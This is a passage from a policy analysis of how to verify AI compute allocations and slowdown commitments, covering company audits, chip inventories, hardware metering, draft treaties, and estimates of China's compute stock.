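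The company then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion matters most when new chips do one kind of work and old chips do another. Suppose it uses 100,000 GB300s for research and 250,000 H100s for customers. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, research gets 50% of the compute, but if it counts as 4, research gets 62%. Larsen and Dean would have the company publish its conversion ratios so that outsiders can dispute them. To recalculate the shares, outsiders would also need to know how many hours of each chip type went to each use.

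Next, AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. It publishes the resulting shares, for example every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

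Publishing a compute report would not be enough to verify a reduction. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers made in public documents, and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. Those claims were about models, not compute budgets, but a compute report would be even harder to check because nobody outside the company can rerun two weeks of its work.

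Larsen and Dean expect penalties for false statements to encourage checking inside the company, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sceptical of legal filings. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

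### What 30 descriptions can catch

The random sample is better at finding large errors than small ones. If mislabelled projects use a fraction f of the compute in the sampled group, the chance that at least one of them appears among 30 is:

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

| Share of compute in mislabelled projects | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 2% | 45% |

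Readers must also recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of catching a 10% error would fall from 96% to 45%. The staff who choose a project's label may also write its description, so the auditor should compare the sampled descriptions with the code and datasets in the log.

If all 30 sampled projects are correctly labelled, an auditor can be 95% confident that mislabelled work makes up less than about 10% of the group. In Larsen and Dean's example, research that doesn't advance capabilities gets 11% of the company's compute after reallocation, so an error of that size would be only about 1% of its total compute. The sample can't detect capabilities work that the company has recorded as customer service or left out of the log.

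### Finding all the chips

Lifland says an auditor has to check that the compute it can see matches the claimed allocation and that there is no compute it can't see. The second check requires an inventory of all the chips the company controls, including those it rents.

Take a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Two weeks have 336 hours, so its chips provide 168 million chip-hours in each reporting period. The auditor can compare this total with the log:

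| | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Owned chips (200,000 H100-equivalents) | 67.2 |
| Rented chips (300,000 H100-equivalents) | 100.8 |
| **Total available** | **168.0** |
| Jobs in the log | 152.8 |
| Estimated idle time | 11.8 |
| **Unexplained** | **3.4** |

The unexplained part is 2% of the total, equal to about 10,000 H100s running for the whole two weeks. Logging software could have broken, or someone could have kept work out of the log. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a design for verification between parties who distrust each other, warns that the audit won't deter cheating if a company can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the arrangement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every bug as a violation. The design calls for tests beforehand to learn what ordinary false alarms look like, and for an agreed series of steps in which the company discloses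 more until the cause is clear.

Idle time needs its own check, because a company that overestimated it could leave real work out of its accounts and still make them balance. At 7% of the total, as in Larsen and Dean's example, idle time comes to 11.8 million chip-hours, more than three times the unexplained part.

The comparison also depends on the total being right. If the inventory omits a rented data centre and the log omits the jobs that ran there, the two still match. The auditor therefore has to build the inventory from other companies' records, such as chip makers' deliveries and cloud providers' bills.

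For a company like Anthropic, those records would come from several suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that the contracts in its prospectus could be worth up to $807 billion. One contract with Amazon runs until 2036, while one with SpaceX can be cancelled by Anthropic from 2027 with 90 days' notice. A yearly inventory could miss a large change in the number of rented chips, so the auditor would have to update it for every report.

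Even a perfect inventory leaves out work that another company does on its own chips and sells as a finished result. Larsen and Dean worry particularly that companies will use this uncounted outside compute or misclassify capabilities work, and want each report to state that the company is doing neither. AI Futures Project's August proposal would also have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An auditor could look for such purchases in the company's payments and datasets, but wouldn't see the supplier's chips.

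### How much compute 6% is

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to distort a report that only informs the public, but once the report limits how much research the company can do, its staff have a reason to label their projects favourably. Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then.

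The 6% is an estimate that isn't based on real audits. VCAD was still a proposal when the figure was published in November 2026. A company could test it by having one team plant mislabelled jobs in the log and measuring how much of that compute an auditor misses. Until someone does this, 6% is better treated as a target than as a known error rate.

For the company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of the total is about 10 million chip-hours every two weeks. If the chips achieve 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak speed:

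10.08 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 14 weeks, the error would add up to 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. An audit with a 6% error could therefore show that a company had moved most of its compute out of research, yet miss enough compute to train a model that the law treats as potentially dangerous.

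A hidden training run would be easier to find than the arithmetic suggests, because the missing compute would have to be in one place. Using 10 million chip-hours in two weeks takes 30,000 H100s connected by fast links. Honest mistakes would more likely be spread over thousands of small jobs on many different chips. An auditor could allow a modest error in the overall shares but insist on a full explanation for every large group of linked chips. This would do more to rule out a hidden run than reducing the overall error from 6% to 5%, which would still leave 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for every two weeks.

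### Why an offset needs more than a cap

An auditor enforcing a cap on capabilities compute needs one figure for each period. An offset credit requires a baseline, a later measurement, and a measurement of the compute that the credit allowed to increase. Errors in the baseline and the later measurement can add up.

The effect depends on what the 6% refers to. It could mean six percentage points of the company's total compute, as in the calculation above, or 6% of each reported figure. The table shows the worst case for both, with total compute constant at 100 units:

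| What the auditor measures | Reported result | True result, with errors of 6 units | True result, with errors of 6% of each figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a cap of 20 | 20 | 14 to 26 | 19 to 21 |
| A cut from 66 to 20 | 46 | 34 to 58 | 41 to 51 |
| A cut from 66 to 56 | 10 | −2 to 22 | 3 to 17 |

The large cut is real in every case. If the company used 26 units after the cut rather than 20, the square-root assumption from the previous section implies that its research would run at 63% of the original pace instead of 55%. But with errors of six units, the small cut might not have happened. To be safe, an authority would have to refuse credit for any reduction smaller than 12 units, or subtract 12 units from every claim.

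If a company mislabelled the same 5 units of research in both periods, the errors would cancel out and the measured cut would still be correct. But the company has an incentive to classify doubtful projects as capabilities work while an authority is setting the baseline, and as something else afterwards. VCAD's random sample covers only projects outside capabilities, so it would not reveal an inflated baseline. To check an offset, the auditor would have to sample both groups, and keep the old logs to apply the same definitions to both periods.

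The baseline also has to cover more than one reporting period, because a company's research compute can rise and fall with its training schedule. A two-week report from the middle of a large training run would set the baseline too high, and one from the weeks after it might set it too low. Averaging over a year would reduce this problem, but VCAD would then need a year of audited reports before anyone could earn a credit. Even then, the average would reflect how much compute the company used in the past, which may differ from how much it would have used without the scheme.

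Checking the increase is just as important. Suppose a company records 5 units of research as customer service. Its apparent cut in research and its apparent customer use would both be 5 units too large, so comparing the totals would not reveal either error. The auditor would have to confirm that the customers existed and that the work was for them. If the company sold the credit, the auditor would also need access to the buyer's accounts and would have to check that any chips one company rented from the other appeared in the right inventory.

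### Evidence from outside the company's log

Several other kinds of evidence could confirm parts of a VCAD report. They differ in how ready they are and in how much a company would have to reveal.

| Evidence | What it could confirm | Readiness in 2026 | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial accounts | Spending on customers and research | Available now | Broad cost categories |
| Cloud providers' records | Rented chips and hours | Providers keep them for billing | Contracts and patterns of use |
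| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Proposed | Number and types of chips |
| Power data | Whether a site is busy | Meters are common | When a site is busy |
| Network fingerprints | Whether recorded traffic occurred | Proposed | Little, until an auditor requests data |
| Metering in hardware | Operations on each chip | Not built into current chips | Depends on the design |

**Financial accounts** already show roughly how a company allocates its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Free access for users accounts for at most the remaining 7%. These categories are too broad to measure a cut in capabilities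 work, since internal use can include safety research. Spending is also an unreliable guide to chip-hours when a company pays different prices for different chips. But accounts could expose a large contradiction, such as a company claiming to use half its compute for paying customers while reporting costs like Anthropic's.

**Cloud providers** could supply better evidence, because they know which chips a customer rented and for how long. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for providers to detect developers who split up or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. They conclude that it would probably work, given realistic assumptions about what providers can see. But providers may have interests of their own. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, resell its Claude models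 and compete with it. An auditor would therefore need the provider's original records, not just a summary.

A **chip registry** would help with chips that a developer owns by recording who holds each one and where. It would also have to record resales and retirements to stay accurate. Export controls already require some tracking of chips that leave the United States, but an auditor would also need to know about those that stay. Even a complete registry would show only how much compute a company could use, not what the compute was used for.

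**Power data** can reveal large sites and test claims about idle chips, because a busy data centre draws much more electricity than an idle one. But it is too imprecise to measure an allocation. If busy chips drew anywhere from 45 to 60% of their rated power, depending on the job, the highest estimate of the number of busy chips from a given meter reading would be a third above the lowest. A power meter also cannot distinguish experiments on a new training method from experiments on a safety technique.

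**Network data** could help to verify customer use. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. From all the traffic, the devices would compute hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a fingerprint and check that the two match. This would make it hard for a company to invent customer requests after the fact, but the fingerprints alone would not show whether a real request came from an ordinary customer or from a partner doing AI research.

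**Metering in hardware** would be the most direct evidence, but current chips cannot provide it reliably. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that whoever controls the computer around the chip, which in an audit would be the company itself, can reset or forge its counters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a possible solution, in which a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors the chip. One example use is counting operations across many chips. Manufacturers could build this system into new hardware or add it to existing hardware, but fitting it to half a million chips would be a large project, and any chips without it would still need another check.

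The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable today or in the near future. This is reasonable if the company cooperates and the auditor can inspect its records. Methods that would work against an uncooperative company are much less mature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes what its author calls a first, high-level design, which experts should try to break on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues still listed verification among the technologies whose development the US government should accelerate.

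### What an audit exposes

To decide whether a project advances capabilities, an auditor has to read its code and understand the idea behind it, which may be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists intellectual property and trade secrets among the legal risks companies would have to manage if they agreed to slow down.

Companies have already struggled to keep a similar commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its practices at the level of "nuts and bolts". Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, but thezvi reports that they have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual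 property to protect. A VCAD auditor would probably meet the same resistance when asking for access to research code, without which misclassified work is hardest to find.

Interviews could reduce how much the auditor has to read. AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties for cheating were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient, although it would still prefer auditors with extensive access. Hiding a large project requires many people to keep quiet, so interviews should work well against deliberate fraud. They are less useful against gradual relabelling, because employees may sincerely believe the new labels are correct.

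Some customers also have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not keep their conversations. Larsen and Dean's log would still show the account, the model and the number of tokens, but not the transcript. The auditor could measure how much compute these customers used but could not read what they used it for. Ending these arrangements would give the auditor the missing transcripts but would expose confidential business and personal information.

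Publishing the reports could also reveal a company's plans to its rivals. They might infer from a sudden rise in the capabilities share that the company had started a major training run. A safety project that used 10% of the compute in the sampled group would have a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. The company could protect some of its plans by giving the auditor its figures every two weeks but publishing them several months later. This would work for a regulator enforcing a cap, but rivals deciding whether to make their own cuts would have to rely on old figures or trust the auditor's word that the company was still complying.

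## Compute limits between countries

If a company hides research from its auditor, a government can punish it. No authority has that power over the United States and China, so each would have to detect the other's cheating largely on its own. This makes it much riskier to let a cut in one country offset an increase in another, and neither of two draft treaties on AI training would allow it. A proposal in the US Congress would instead link the two countries' totals so that growth in American compute would permit growth in Chinese compute.

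### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and its members would review the limits at least once a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a longer draft written for the research institute MIRI, would put the United States and China in charge, each with a veto.

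| | Miotti and Wasil | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ |
| Allowed under supervision | Systems from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training runs from 10²² FLOP up to the ban |
| Existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | People can keep using them |
| Chips | Countries declare large concentrations | Inspectors monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |

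Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, but two years to reach 10²⁴. The cluster limit also includes a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, which avoids part of the problem with converting chips by arithmetic speed alone. Ten H200s count as only 10 H100-equivalents, but they have 1,410 GB of memory, so they would need monitoring.

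They also count operations both as performed and as converted to 16-bit equivalents, then use the higher figure so that a developer can't lower its total by changing the number format. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which leaves it unclear how to count training in shorter formats.

### Why the treaties don't allow trading

Neither draft gives countries a total allowance of training compute. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to each system or training run, so a country that trains nothing has no unused allowance to sell. Neither draft lets a country exceed its limits by making a cut elsewhere.

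Scher and colleagues would let countries transfer chips, with 14 days' notice and approval from a technical body. Transfers between members would normally go ahead, but the country that received the chips couldn't use them for a larger training run. The technical body could exempt some work, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, from the training limits based on its purpose, and the country wouldn't have to cut anything in return.

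They don't discuss trading, but it would not fit their aim. They believe that a single superintelligent system could cause human extinction, so its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Cancelling some dangerous training runs would not make another one safe, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide saved in one country can make up for a tonne emitted in another because both affect the same atmosphere.

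Other countries could also undo a cut. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without stopping anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Countries might also withdraw from an agreement. Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Tradable limits would create a similar risk, since a country could buy the right to more compute, install the chips and then leave. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires only six months' notice for withdrawal.

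### A limit tied to the American total

In an August 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10% of the US total. The Commerce Department would add up the chips China made and the chips foreign companies sold there, and could refuse export licences that would take China over the limit.

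| US total (million H100-equivalents) | China's limit at 10% | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 40 | 4 | 36 |

Each 10 million H100-equivalents that the United States adds would raise China's limit by 1 million. Moolenaar wants an "ever-widening gap", and the gap in the table does grow from 9 million to 36 million, but China's limit also quadruples. A relative limit can preserve an American lead, but it can't cap the world's total compute.

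If the United States retired 2 million of its 20 million chips, China's limit would fall by 200,000. But refusing export licences can't make China switch off chips it already has or stop making its own, so the rule would be of little use in a deal where both countries cut compute.

Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) would lower the limit to 5% and apply it to the combined total for China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, counting chips they rent abroad. Officials would normally refuse a licence that took the total over 5%. AIP's tracking page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

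The bill would apply the limit to several measures, including processing power and memory bandwidth. The H20, for example, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, so exports of it would use up the bandwidth limit faster than the processing limit.

Moolenaar had objected to a simple chip count in an earlier letter about a reported limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If all the chips were H100s, they would add 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, but if they were B200s, they would add about 1.25 million.

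### How much compute China has

To enforce a percentage limit, officials need to know both totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It adds up the chips China bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or rented abroad.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
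| Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 |
| Rented abroad | about 1 million |
| Made in China | roughly 900,000, the remainder |

The number of legally imported chips is known most precisely, because the companies that sell them publish financial accounts. ChinaTalk estimates it at between 395,000 and 570,000. The number of smuggled chips is much less certain, and the think tank CNAS estimates it at between 17,500 and 780,000 for 2024.

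Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 200,000 above the sum of ChinaTalk's figures for the two years. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents.

Rented compute could make an even bigger difference. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure fits news reports better, but the upper one is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's compute.

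A second ChinaTalk estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, adds up the compute that Chinese organisations would need to train and run their models, and also comes to about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck. The largest inference category in the second estimate assumes that Chinese businesses use AI services at about 40% of the US level, and companies in both countries disclose little about that use.

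The uncertainty about China's total would greatly affect when exports could resume under the 5% limit. The US total would have to reach 36 million H100-equivalents if China has 1.8 million, or 96 million if China has 4.8 million. Suppose the United States has 12 million and doubles its total every year, while China's stays the same. Exports could then resume after about 19 months under the low estimate, or three years under the high one.

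### What a 10% retirement would be worth

Suppose China offered to retire 10% of its compute in return for permission to train more, or for a concession from the United States. That would be 280,000 H100-equivalents under the central estimate, but could be from 180,000 to 480,000 across the interval. If China had 4.8 million and declared 1.8 million, it could appear to keep its promise by retiring 180,000, less than 4% of its actual compute.

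China would also choose which chips to give up. According to ChinaTalk's figures, it bought A100s, A800s and similar AMD chips equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, so China might soon have replaced many of these chips anyway. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and would have scrapped 6% of them (168,000) within a year anyway, the promise would be responsible for only 112,000 of the 280,000 retired.

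New chips could quickly cancel out even a real cut. If China's compute were doubling every year, it would recover from a 10% retirement in about eight weeks. Better algorithms could do the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make up for a 10% cut in about five weeks. Their draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods and AI chips.

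A large retirement would also be weak evidence that a country was obeying a ban on training. Ten thousand H100s, less than 0.4% of China's estimated compute, could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. A government could destroy 280,000 H100-equivalents in front of foreign inspectors and still have enough hidden chips for a banned training run.

The promise would still have some value if China destroyed working chips, because its immediate capacity would fall. But without a reliable inventory and control of new chips, the promise would be a poor offset for a lasting increase elsewhere.

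### Making a retirement count

A country can earn credit for retiring chips only if the other side knows what stock they come from. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would have 120 days to register its large clusters, including the type, number and location of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

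They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably clusters of 10,000 too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Smuggled chips add to the problem, since a country that registered them would be admitting to evading export controls. An amnesty might encourage it to declare them, but would also reward the smuggling.

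AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors with access to staff and equipment could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible at known sites, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding the others.

Inspectors also have to see the chips destroyed. Scher and colleagues would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, and would normally ban resale of the parts. This is sensible for a limit because it stops a country from keeping working chips by calling them broken. But in a credit scheme, it would let a country earn credit by destroying chips that had already failed. Inspectors would have to test the chips first and give less credit for those near the end of their useful lives.

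New production is the other source of uncertainty. The draft would require tracking chips from the factory to a monitored data centre and stopping production wherever tracking was impossible. The United States and China could also agree to cap the number of AI chips produced each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. A few companies dominate the supply chain, which makes production easier to monitor, though China is building its own supply chain.

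Any credit scheme would also have to count rented chips, because a country could otherwise destroy chips at home and rent the same amount of compute abroad. In a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Moolenaar welcomed an American decision to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. That decision covers purchases, but a Chinese company might still rent the chips.

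If countries met all these conditions, they could trade without estimating a baseline. Suppose one country destroyed 280,000 working H100-equivalents and gave up the right to replace them, and another produced 280,000 more than its usual share. The total would stay the same, as in allowance trading.

### Trading or separate limits

The best argument for trading is that it could help countries with different needs agree on a limit sooner. Suppose two countries each received the right to install 1 million H100-equivalents a year, but one wanted 1.3 million and the other needed only 700,000. The first might refuse to sign an agreement with equal limits. If it could buy the second country's unused 300,000, both might sign without first settling whose needs were more important. Smaller countries would also have a reason to join, because they could sell any allowance they didn't use.

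Trading could concentrate compute in the countries that worry others most. Suppose the United States and China each had 60 units and 40 smaller countries had 2 units each. If the smaller countries sold all their units and the two large ones bought equal amounts, each large country would have 100. The world total would still be 200, but the United States and China would each have two thirds more than before. They would probably not sell to each other, because a sale would strengthen the seller's main rival.

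Cheating would also be harder to correct. If a country sold 30 units and inspectors later found that it was still using half of them, the total would be 15 units too high even if the buyer had obeyed the rules. The buyer would not want to switch off chips it had paid for, and the seller might refuse to cut further. With separate limits, inspectors would compare each country's compute with its own limit, and one country's cheating wouldn't affect what another was allowed to do.

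Fixed limits suit training runs, because a single run could be dangerous however little compute other countries used. But countries might safely trade rights to install chips in monitored data centres that run existing models, as long as no country could accumulate too many. The seller should destroy its chips before the buyer installs new ones, so that a delay in dismantling, like the Soviet Union's under SALT I, would not raise the total.
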